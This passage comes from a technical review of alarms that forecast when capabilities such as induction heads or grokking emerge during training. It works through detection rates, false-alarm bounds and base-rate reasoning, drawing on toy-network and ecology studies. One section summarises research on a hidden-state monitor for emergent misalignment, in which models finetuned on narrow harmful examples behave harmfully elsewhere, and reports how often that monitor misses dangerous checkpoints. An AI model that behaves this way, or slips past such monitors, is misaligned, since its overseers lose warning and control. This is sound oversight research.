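- **Wrong structure.** The network settled on an internal solution that does not lead to the capability.
- **Deliberately blocked.** The experimenter removed something the capability needs, such as a layer or a pattern in the data.

Deliberately blocked runs give the clearest false-alarm counts, because more training would not produce the event.

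### Induction in a simple language

Howe's thirty main runs used an artificial language in which the probabilities for the next token depended only on the current token. Passages also repeated at varying distances, so a network could predict the repeats only by finding the earlier copy. In a trial run, Howe found that an earlier design let networks copy from a fixed distance instead.

The precursor alarm gave a median of 975 steps of warning in these runs, compared with 50 for the best loss threshold. But it ranked the runs no better than the loss did, so it failed on rank correlation, the only measure of success Howe had registered. The protocol now requires both the correlation and the lead time.

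Howe then forecast that the event would occur 975 steps after the alarm, and used the errors on 15 of the runs to set the width of the error range. With only 15 runs, the standard formula for a nominal coverage of 90% uses the largest error. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 events.

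Howe trained 15 networks as negative cases, ten on the same language without repetition and five with one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. In the ten runs without repetition, the highest previous-token scores were between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold.

Howe had expected false alarms in these ten runs, but the precursor did not form. The current token already contains everything needed to predict the next one, so using the previous token helps only if text repeats. The false-alarm count therefore comes from easy negatives, because nothing in their training rewarded the component that triggers the alarm.

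### A precursor that forms for another reason

The harder test used Howe's other language, where the previous token helps select the probabilities for the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. Howe used this language to train ten networks that could not develop induction, and the precursor alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Designing such a language took three attempts. In one failed version, the extra pattern was too hard to learn, so there was no training pressure for the head to form. In another, the model had so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the training budget.

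The fix was to require both the precursor and a behavioural signal, an early and gradual sign of copying, at the same evaluation. This combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that acquired copying, it had a median lead time of 1,900 steps and ranked the runs perfectly. The behavioural signal was also unreliable on its own, because it briefly went off too early in two of those runs.

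The combined alarm probably gave no false alarms because a network that cannot copy is unlikely to show early signs of copying. However, to use it, the operator has to know which behaviour to test for, which was not necessary with the precursor alone.

The behavioural signal probably determined the timing as well. In all of Howe's runs, the alarm came at least 73.9% of the way to the event, so a lead time of 1,900 steps implies an alarm after step 5,300. The precursor had crossed its threshold by step 4,400 in every blocked run. If it formed as early in the other runs, the behavioural signal was what delayed the alarm. This would reverse the result in the simple language, where early behaviour was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the event (−0.03).

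Over all 33 blocked runs, the precursor alone gave ten false alarms, or 30%. That figure depends on the mix of languages among the runs, because the rate was zero in the simple languages and 100% in the language that rewarded the precursor. A developer would need to know which kind of language ordinary text resembles more. Previous-token heads seem likely to be useful for many things in ordinary text, so the language that rewarded the precursor may be the better guide.

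### Blind tests and the 0.84 rule

Howe tested frozen rules on three configurations that had not been used to set them. In the table, t is the step at which the alarm went off.

| Change from the original runs | Forecast for the event | Events inside the forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different table of token probabilities | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
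| New learning rate | 1.11t to 1.36t | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

(The two negatives in the last row follow from the preprint's totals.)

The forecast changed because a further experiment showed that the delay between alarm and event was not fixed. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The assumption of a fixed delay had passed the first two tests because the changes made in those tests barely affected how quickly the networks reached the event.

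Howe then noticed that the alarm came at about the same fraction of the way to the event in all 80 usable runs. The median was 0.843 and the range was 0.739 to 0.898, so the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe found this pattern after seeing the results, then tested it unchanged on the new learning rate. It is unknown why the fraction is near 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that other learnable patterns compete with induction for the network's updates.

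The new forecast is much less precise than the fixed delay. An alarm at step 5,500, typical of the original runs, gives an interval of almost 1,400 steps, from about step 6,100 to step 7,480. The fixed delay gave an interval of 300 steps, and the whole spread among the thirty seeds was 1,750. The rule works across learning rates, but its interval has lost most of its advantage over a constant forecast for one configuration. In the last test the event came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval might be enough, but it would need its own test.

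Public models provide some evidence from other architectures. Howe found that the precursor appeared before copying in two generations of OLMo, a family of open language models, as it did in Pythia. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 but no advantage on repeated text. However, all seven public series that Howe examined eventually learned to copy, so there were no negative runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

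### Failures on the grokking runs

The 466 grokking runs included transformers learning modular arithmetic and small networks classifying handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe changed the training to encourage certain representations or to hold the weight norm fixed. These interventions shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

On ordinary digit runs, a forecaster that combined several features had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay before grokking, and raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. It failed on runs with interventions, for the same reason that it had raised no false alarms on the ordinary runs.

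The forecaster had learned to use the weight norm as context. Ordinary networks generalize only when the norm is in a certain range, so ignoring promising signals outside that range prevents false alarms. But some interventions held the norm outside that range, and those networks grokked anyway, without useful warning from the forecaster. A simpler probe of the hidden states did not depend on the norm and still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but without that context it was prone to false alarms on negatives that resembled successful runs.

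Suppressing false alarms can make a signal less robust to changes in training. A feature suppresses them by recording what usually accompanies the event, and a new training recipe can change that. Howe reduced the problem by replacing the learned range of norms with one taken from earlier work on why norms matter. This gave a median lead time of 12,400 steps under the interventions, with no misses, but it requires already understanding the mechanism.

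Thresholds fitted on the arithmetic task also failed to transfer to the digit task, and vice versa. A threshold depends on the scale of the signal on the task it was fitted on. For example, if a score reached 1.0 before grokking on one task but only 0.3 on another, a threshold of 0.5 from the first task would miss every event on the second. A threshold of 0.15 from the second task could trigger an alarm far too early on the first.

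On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% cap. The negative runs had built the relevant structure, but something else blocked generalization. They showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before their events, so any threshold low enough to warn of the real events also triggered false alarms in the negative runs. Xu's commutator defect may have a similar weakness, because it also grew in networks that never grokked.

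The most striking failure came from a spectral probe that needed no correct answers. It had a median lead time of 34,200 steps in validation, but in a confirmation test it raised alarms in new runs with the wrong structure. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the intervention.

Suppose ten runs receive an intervention and grok, while ten untreated runs do not. A signal that responds only to the intervention scores ten hits and no false alarms. If the intervention begins at the start of training, the lead time is also very long. To reveal the mistake, someone has to apply the intervention to runs that cannot grok, where the signal will produce false alarms.

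### Alarm counts from other monitors

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report a full set of counts for another grokking alarm. They track a transformer's probabilities for the correct answers on 100 training examples. In each window of steps, they fit a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changes. The alarm goes off when the rule fits much worse than usual for that run. The event is reaching 99% accuracy on unseen examples.

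| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught in time | Negative runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times the baseline, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The middle rule, chosen in advance, had a median lead time of 1,068 steps. On another group of seeds, with five grokking runs and eleven negatives, the same rule never went off, so it missed every event. The baseline multiple that suited one group of seeds failed on another, even though the task and network were the same.

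The paper also reports a score of 0.93 for how well the signal ranks grokking runs above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score cannot describe the same alarms as the table, because a detector that catches 40% of events at a 25% false-alarm rate can score at most 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The score probably includes high values that occur after grokking has begun, which are too late to serve as a warning.

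Some of the false alarms may also be misclassified. The twelve negatives appear to be networks with weak or no weight decay, and every run ended at step 6,000. Weaker weight decay delays grokking, so some of these networks might have grokked with more training.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower error rates for a different event, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The monitor measures how far the model's hidden states have moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A predictor fitted to earlier runs uses this movement to predict the rate of harmful answers, and the monitor flags a checkpoint when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

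Over 36 new runs, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five flagged safe checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early warnings. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered an alarm. But only 4 of the 24 dangerous runs triggered an alarm before they became dangerous. The alarm came at the first dangerous checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other 4. The median lead time was zero, so the monitor detects misalignment well but seldom predicts it.

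This study also has a counterpart to Howe's harder language. Nghiem and colleagues trained matching models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless training also moved the hidden states, in one model 72% as much as the dangerous training did. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, because it used the pattern across all seven directions.

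Its thresholds did not always transfer. The original monitors, which came from runs that trained only a small set of added weights, missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues applied them to runs that updated all the weights. The version used for the main results missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger 14-billion-parameter model, and refitting it on that model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

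In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tracked the rank of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model during training. Rank is roughly the number of directions that the model's hidden states use. Training on the same eight examples over and over raised the rank and made the loss on held-out text 75% higher than in healthy runs. Researchers usually treat falling rank as a sign of damage, so an alarm based on that sign would have missed this case.

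An alarm for movement in either direction caught all three kinds of damage in every test. It fired before an alarm on the held-out loss in only one of nine comparisons, by 10 steps. It also gave false alarms on healthy runs outside the calibration set, which contained only two seeds. Healthy runs drift during training, and two seeds give little information about how much that drift varies.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests a way of allowing for drift in image networks that learn without labels, using 26 runs with a decline and 13 without. Comparing each run with healthy runs at the same epoch, instead of with its own early epochs, greatly reduced false alarms for one signal while keeping the number of timely alarms about the same. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing the first results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new runs.

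*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) also includes control runs that did not grok. Its signal distinguished the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. The crossing that marks the transition appears in the pooled curves only after the researchers align the runs by when they grokked. An operator does not know in advance when a run will grok, so a live alarm would have to rely on each run's own curve.

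### Predicting failed training

The largest counts come from *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026), which predicts failed training rather than a new mechanism. Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They counted a run as failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a fixed minimum, such as 45% for one type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

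The predictor uses the settings and the early training record, which includes the loss, training accuracy, growth of the weight norm and consistency of the gradients. For that CIFAR-10 network, the test set contained 782 runs still active after five epochs, of which 289 later failed. The predictor missed 19 of these failures, or 6.6%. The published precision implies 12 false alarms among the 493 successful runs, or 2.4%. Across all six combinations of network and dataset, miss rates ranged from about 4% to 7% and false-alarm rates from about 1% to 3%.

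After one epoch, the predictor had caught all but about 27 failures on the CIFAR-10 network, with about 10 false alarms. Waiting longer helped only a little. Most of the failures it still missed after five epochs were runs that seemed to learn at a moderate pace, then levelled off just below the minimum or collapsed.

These low rates don't carry over to alarms for mechanisms. A failing run often has an unusual loss or accuracy within the first epoch, whereas a mechanism can form with almost no effect on either. The settings also differed from run to run, and knowing them helped prediction. When Naik and colleagues added the settings to the loss and accuracy curves, their average error in predicting final accuracy fell from about 7.5 to 4.0 percentage points. Howe's thirty runs had identical settings, so the alarm had to pick up differences between seeds. Naik and colleagues never repeated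 a configuration with another seed, so we can't estimate from their results how well their predictor would detect such differences.

They also chose many configurations near the boundary between success and failure, where prediction is hardest. An ordinary search over settings would contain a different mix of runs, so the same predictor could have different error rates.

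## What base rates toy studies can establish

The share of runs that fail in a study affects how often its alarms are correct. In the CIFAR-10 test set that Naik and colleagues used, 37% of the runs failed, and about 96% of the predictor's alarms were correct. If only 5% had failed, about 67% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

People use the term "base rate" for three different quantities:

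| Quantity | Definition | What determines it in a toy study |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all monitored runs in which the event occurs | Which runs the experimenter decides to train |
| False-alarm rate | Share of negative runs that set off the alarm | The detector and the kind of negative run |
| Miss rate | Share of runs with the event but no alarm before it | The detector and the kind of positive run |

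Howe trained 118 language models and blocked induction in 33 of them, so at most 72% could develop it. Adding ten more blocked runs would have lowered that maximum to 66% without any change in the detector. Xu chose settings that favour grokking: strong weight decay, which makes networks grok within a practical number of steps, and scarce training data, which amplifies the effect. In the SCAN and Dyck experiments, 27 of 29 runs (93%) grokked, but that rate reflects Xu's choices and can't be used to estimate how often networks grok elsewhere.

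The false-alarm rate and the miss rate do describe the detector, but only on the kinds of run that the study contains.

### How little a zero rules out

Suppose an alarm stays silent in all n negative runs. If its true false-alarm rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

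| Negative runs, all silent | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe's combined alarm, which requires both a previous-token head and early signs of copying, did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 8.7%. But in 23 of those runs the head never reached its threshold, so the alarm could not have gone off whatever the copying signal did. Only the other ten runs, in the harder language, tested whether the copying condition prevents false alarms. For runs like those, the limit is 26%.

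When the count is above zero, the exact 95% interval excludes any rate that would produce a count at least that high, or at least that low, less than 2.5% of the time. Xu's alarm missed one of 12 grokking runs on SCAN, which gives an interval of about 0.2% to 38% for the miss rate. Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied had loss spikes, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the spike rate.

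That second interval assumes that model size makes no difference, yet both spikes occurred among the ten largest models. The interval for those ten runs alone is 2.5% to 56%, while the upper limit for the forty smaller models, which had no spikes, is 7%. If spikes were equally likely at every size, both would fall in the largest group about 4% of the time. The pooled rate may therefore be too low for the largest models and too high for the others.

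### Why ten seeds are not ten recipes

These limits also assume that the runs are independent samples from the population of interest. Ten seeds of one configuration sample only that configuration's behavior. They share an architecture, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, any of which could be why the alarm works. The fifty Pythia runs used the same code, text collection and hyperparameters at each size, so they measure how much the outcome varies across repeats of that setup. Xu's SCAN experiments even used the same split between training and test examples in every run.

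Howe's results show that an upper limit on a false-alarm rate can be far wrong outside the population it came from. The precursor alarm did not fire in any of the 23 blocked runs in the simple languages, which puts its false-alarm rate there below 12%. In the harder language it gave false alarms in all ten runs, which would happen less than once in a billion experiments if the rate were 12%. The limit was correct for seeds in the simple languages but did not apply to the harder language.

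Survey statisticians allow for this kind of similarity with an effective sample size. If a study has n runs in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, then

effective n ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Thirty silent runs, ten seeds for each of three recipes, give an upper limit of 9.5% if the runs are independent. If ρ = 0.5, the effective number of runs is about 5.5 and the limit rises to roughly 42%. If all ten seeds of a recipe always agree, the study has only three independent results and the limit is 63%.

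An experimenter who wants a false-alarm rate for training in general should therefore train one or two seeds of many recipes instead of many seeds of one. The recipes also have to resemble the ones people use. A random sample of two-layer networks trained on artificial languages would estimate the rate only for such networks.

### How often an alarm is right

An operator whose alarm has just gone off needs the positive predictive value, the probability that the event will follow. Bayes' rule gives it as

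πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the prevalence, d is the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 runs with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 8.7%.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 435 | 92% |
| 10% | 950 | 783 | 55% |
| 1% | 95 | 861 | 10% |

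The detector is the same in every row, but at a prevalence of 1%, the 9,900 runs without the event produce many more alarms than the 100 runs with it. Statistical tests have the same problem. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives the risk that a positive result is false as 26% when the prior probability of a real effect is 50%, and 76% when it is 10%.

The 8.7% is an upper limit, and the true false-alarm rate could be much lower. If it were 0.1%, about 91% of alarms would be right at 1% prevalence. Thirty-three silent runs cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 8.7%. An experimenter would need around 310 silent runs to show that the rate is below about 0.96%, which would mean that at least half the alarms are right at that prevalence.

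Base rates matter most for capabilities that appear in some training runs but not others. They matter little for events such as the formation of induction heads, which nearly always happens in transformers with two or more layers trained on ordinary text. An alarm for induction would almost always be followed by the event eventually. The operator would use it to learn when the event will occur, so a study of that alarm should concentrate on timing errors.

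### Many checkpoints and many signals

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, and tracking several signals multiplies the number of checks. With ten signals and Pythia's 154 checkpoints, a monitor makes 1,540 checks per run. If each check has a false-alarm probability of 0.1% and all are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^1,540 ≈ 79%.

If the ten signals always moved together, the monitor would in effect make only 154 checks, and the figure would be about 14%. The figure for real signals should fall somewhere in between, and correlation between neighbouring checkpoints lowers it further.

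If checks are independent, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000 per check to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per run. Verifying such a low rate for each signal separately would be hard. The operator could more simply run the whole monitor, with all its signals and its real checkpoint schedule, on complete negative runs. If the monitor raises no alarms in 59 such runs, its false-alarm rate per run is probably below 5%, however the signals are correlated.

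Agreement between two signals is useful evidence only if the signals fail for different reasons. If the signals were independent, requiring both to go off at the same checkpoint would reduce the 79% to about 0.7%. But they come from the same weights, and a single ordinary cause can move several of them. For example, a learning-rate decay can lower the loss, raise the largest curvature and raise an LLC estimate within the same few hundred steps.

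### Choosing cases because they changed

The prosecutor's fallacy is the common mistake of confusing the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which the evidence would turn up with probability 0.996 if the suspect were guilty, about 250 times its probability if the suspect were innocent. If 1,000 other people were equally likely suspects beforehand, the probability of guilt would still be only about 20%, so a prosecutor who presented it as 0.996 would be committing the fallacy.

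Ecologists risk the same confusion when they test early-warning signals on past collapses. A system approaching a tipping point often recovers more slowly from disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. Its fluctuations then become larger and last longer, so their variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements) rise. A set of past collapses can show what share of them followed such a rise, but not how often a rise is followed by a collapse.

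Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, also found that selecting systems because they collapsed can create the signal. They simulated populations under constant conditions that never approached a tipping point, though chance fluctuations occasionally pushed one below a threshold and it collapsed. They selected 266 of these chance collapses and computed variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window over the measurements before each one. They summarized each trend with Kendall's τ, which is +1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and −1 if every later value is lower. The collapsed populations showed rising trends more often than the simulated populations as a whole. An ecologist who had data only from the collapses could have mistaken those trends for evidence of an approaching tipping point.

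John Drake replied in 2013 that the bias might be useful. If variance and autocorrelation rise before chance collapses, perhaps they can forecast such collapses, which researchers had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, called this interpretation "too generous" and repeated the analysis on a system that has nothing to collapse into:

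dX = −αX dt + σ dB.

The first term pulls X back towards zero, its only stable point, and the second adds noise. They used α = 5 and σ = 3.5, which gives X a typical spread of about 1.1, and selected the runs in which X fell to −4 or lower. The same rising trends appeared before these large deviations, even though X was always going to return to zero.

The reason is that large deviations are rare but fast. The average wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size, while its duration grows only logarithmically with size. X can only move far from the centre, against the restoring force, through a quick succession of steps in the same direction. Such a succession has high autocorrelation and ends in unusually large values, so the variance rises too.

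Drake's suggestion may still partly hold in a system that has a threshold, since a population that has already shrunk is closer to collapse. But population size shows that directly, and a trend in its variance may add little information.

### Warning signals with the quiet cases included

Studies still commonly select their samples by outcome. Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, analysed 9,401 students who had stopped using a mathematics-practice program and found signs of critical slowing down in 88.2% of them. They give no matching figure for students who carried on. The warning rule could well be triggered often in that group too, because it needs only two successive extreme values on any of six indicators. Two of the six measure the same quantity, since the return rate is one minus the autocorrelation.

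Saqr and colleagues also regard the lateness of the warnings as a sign of critical slowing down, because only 0.1% came in the first quarter of a student's activity. But they computed the indicators over a window of 50 problems, and the average student solved 178, so a typical student finished the first quarter before filling one window. The last quarter also contained slightly fewer warnings than the third.

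Studies that include quiet cases give much less favourable results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested a range of indicators on plankton records from nine lakes. Forty-four of the records led up to a critical transition (an abrupt shift that a small change in conditions can trigger), and 242 did not. Most indicators did no better than chance.

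Results for EWSNet, a machine-learning detector, show why both error rates are necessary. On monthly data, one version detected 92% of the transitions but also raised false alarms in 80% of the records without one. Testing it only on records that ended in a transition would have missed those false alarms. With 44 transitions in 286 records, about 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm for every record. A second version, whose training data were scaled differently, raised false alarms in 23% of the monthly records without a transition but detected only 12% of the transitions.

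O'Brien and colleagues identified critical transitions in only four groups of plankton, each in a different lake, so their 44 records are closer to four independent cases. They also chose the data processing that gave the best predictions on the lakes with transitions, to represent the best case for the indicators.

The financial study *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose strongly before every known market crash it examined, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. A study that looked only at the periods before crashes would have missed those seven false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used simulations to test a variance alarm set to catch 90% of approaching transitions, and found a false-alarm rate of 49% under what the paper calls a best-case scenario.

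Experiments can avoid selection on the outcome, but ecological experiments usually have tiny samples. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, researchers added predators to a lake over three years and saw warning signals more than a year before its food web changed. They monitored one neighbouring lake for comparison. Even if that lake gave no warning, a single control would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 95%.

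### Studies that start from tasks known to grok

Research on grokking often starts from a task on which networks are known to grok and then looks for a quantity that changes before grokking. In Xu's SCAN and Dyck experiments, only two runs did not grok, which is too few to learn much about false alarms. Xu's fit of the lead times also includes only runs in which the alarm went off before grokking, so it leaves out any misses.

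Chance fluctuations can also create a signal here, as they did in the simulated populations. Suppose an experimenter dates the event to the first checkpoint at which a noisy test accuracy passes a threshold. Accuracy is more likely to cross the threshold when noise pushes it up. If the experimenter computes the signal from the same test examples, the signal may share that noise and appear to rise just before the event. Using separate examples for the signal and the event removes this connection. Xu's requirement that accuracy stay high for three evaluations in a row reduces it.

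Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments to avoid the selection bias, because the experimenter can keep the replicates that do not collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, also recommends experiments and comparisons across replicate systems, and treats the signals mainly as a source of hypotheses. Small neural networks are far easier to replicate than lakes. An experimenter can list the training recipes in advance, train every run to the same high limit and score them all. If the list includes recipes near the boundary between grokking and failing to grok, the runs that fail will resemble those that succeed, which makes the false-alarm rate a harder test.

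### What small networks can show

One carefully tested failure proves that the failure is possible, regardless of how cases were sampled. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) used simple ecological models to show that the most common warning signals can fail to appear before a collapse. This refuted the claim that the signals are universal. The signals can be missing because the system loses stability in a particular direction, and a measurement that barely responds to movement in that direction will barely change. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified the opposite failure in classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions.

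Toy networks provide the same kind of proof for developmental signals. In Howe's harder language, one group of runs never developed induction, yet a previous-token head formed in every one of them. Carroll and colleagues' transformers lost a general solution while their training loss improved smoothly. Anyone who claims that such failures are impossible in larger networks now has to explain why size would prevent them. The results do not show how common the failures are.

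Small networks are also good for comparing detectors, because two detectors can monitor the same runs. An unusual set of seeds therefore cannot explain why Howe's precursor alarm gave so much more warning than the best loss threshold. A comparison can still depend on the recipe, since the combined alarm was better than the precursor alone only on Howe's harder language.

The most transferable results may be those showing how an error rate changes when an experimenter varies one factor. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay between alarm and event more than doubled. The exact factor may be specific to those networks, but any rule with a fixed delay needs checking after such a change. Small samples can reveal only large effects. Ten false alarms in ten runs of one kind and none in ten of another is a clear difference, but if the counts were three and one, a difference at least that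 large would arise by chance more than half the time.

### What transfer to a large run would require

Before applying an error rate from a toy study to a large training run, an operator would need evidence that the same event and precursor exist in the large model. For induction, the precursor's appearance before copying in Pythia and OLMo is such evidence. The operator would also have to use the same checkpoint schedule, number of signals and alarm rule as the toy study, because changing any of them changes the chance of an error.

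The rate should also have stayed similar across recipes. One way to test this is to set the thresholds on several recipes and score the alarm on a held-out one. The recipes should differ in size, so that any trend in the error rates is visible, and their schedules should include ordinary disturbances of a large run, such as learning-rate decay and changes in the data mixture. Howe advises repeating the calibration after any change that could affect how quickly the event arrives.

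No toy study can supply the prevalence. If no earlier model has had a capability, there are no past runs to count, so the operator has to judge from other evidence how likely the capability is to emerge.

The hardest requirement to meet is a set of negative runs at large scale. Howe acknowledges that developers of the largest models have only one run of each kind and none with a capability blocked. But Howe thinks blocking is possible in principle at any scale, and calls a library of blocked runs the most actionable thing to carry over from the small experiments.

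The compute needed depends mostly on when the mechanism forms. In Pythia, copying appeared by about 2.1 billion tokens in a run of 300 billion. A blocked run twice that long would use 1.4% of the compute of a full run, so the 59 silent runs needed for a 5% limit would use about 83% of the compute of one full run. If a mechanism forms halfway through training, each blocked run would have to cover at least half the full length, and 59 of them would use as much compute as about 30 full runs. Starting the blocked runs from a shared checkpoint would save compute, but they would then share most of their history and count as fewer independent samples.

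It is also hard to block the capability without changing much else. Howe removed all repetition from an artificial language, but names and phrases recur throughout ordinary text, and removing that repetition would change the text so much that the absence of an alarm would be hard to interpret. Howe's other method, using a single layer, cannot produce a large modern model. To block knowledge of a narrow subject, a developer could filter out the relevant documents, although the filter would probably miss some. A penalty during training, like the one that suppressed grammatical ability in BERT, would leave the text and the size of the network unchanged. But the penalty could itself set off an alarm, since the penalized BERT runs had a new break in their loss.

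All these methods require knowing what the capability depends on. Blocked runs therefore seem feasible, at least in medium-sized models, for mechanisms that form early and researchers already understand. They seem much less feasible for a capability that appears late in a very large run and whose components nobody has identified, which is when a developer would most want a warning.
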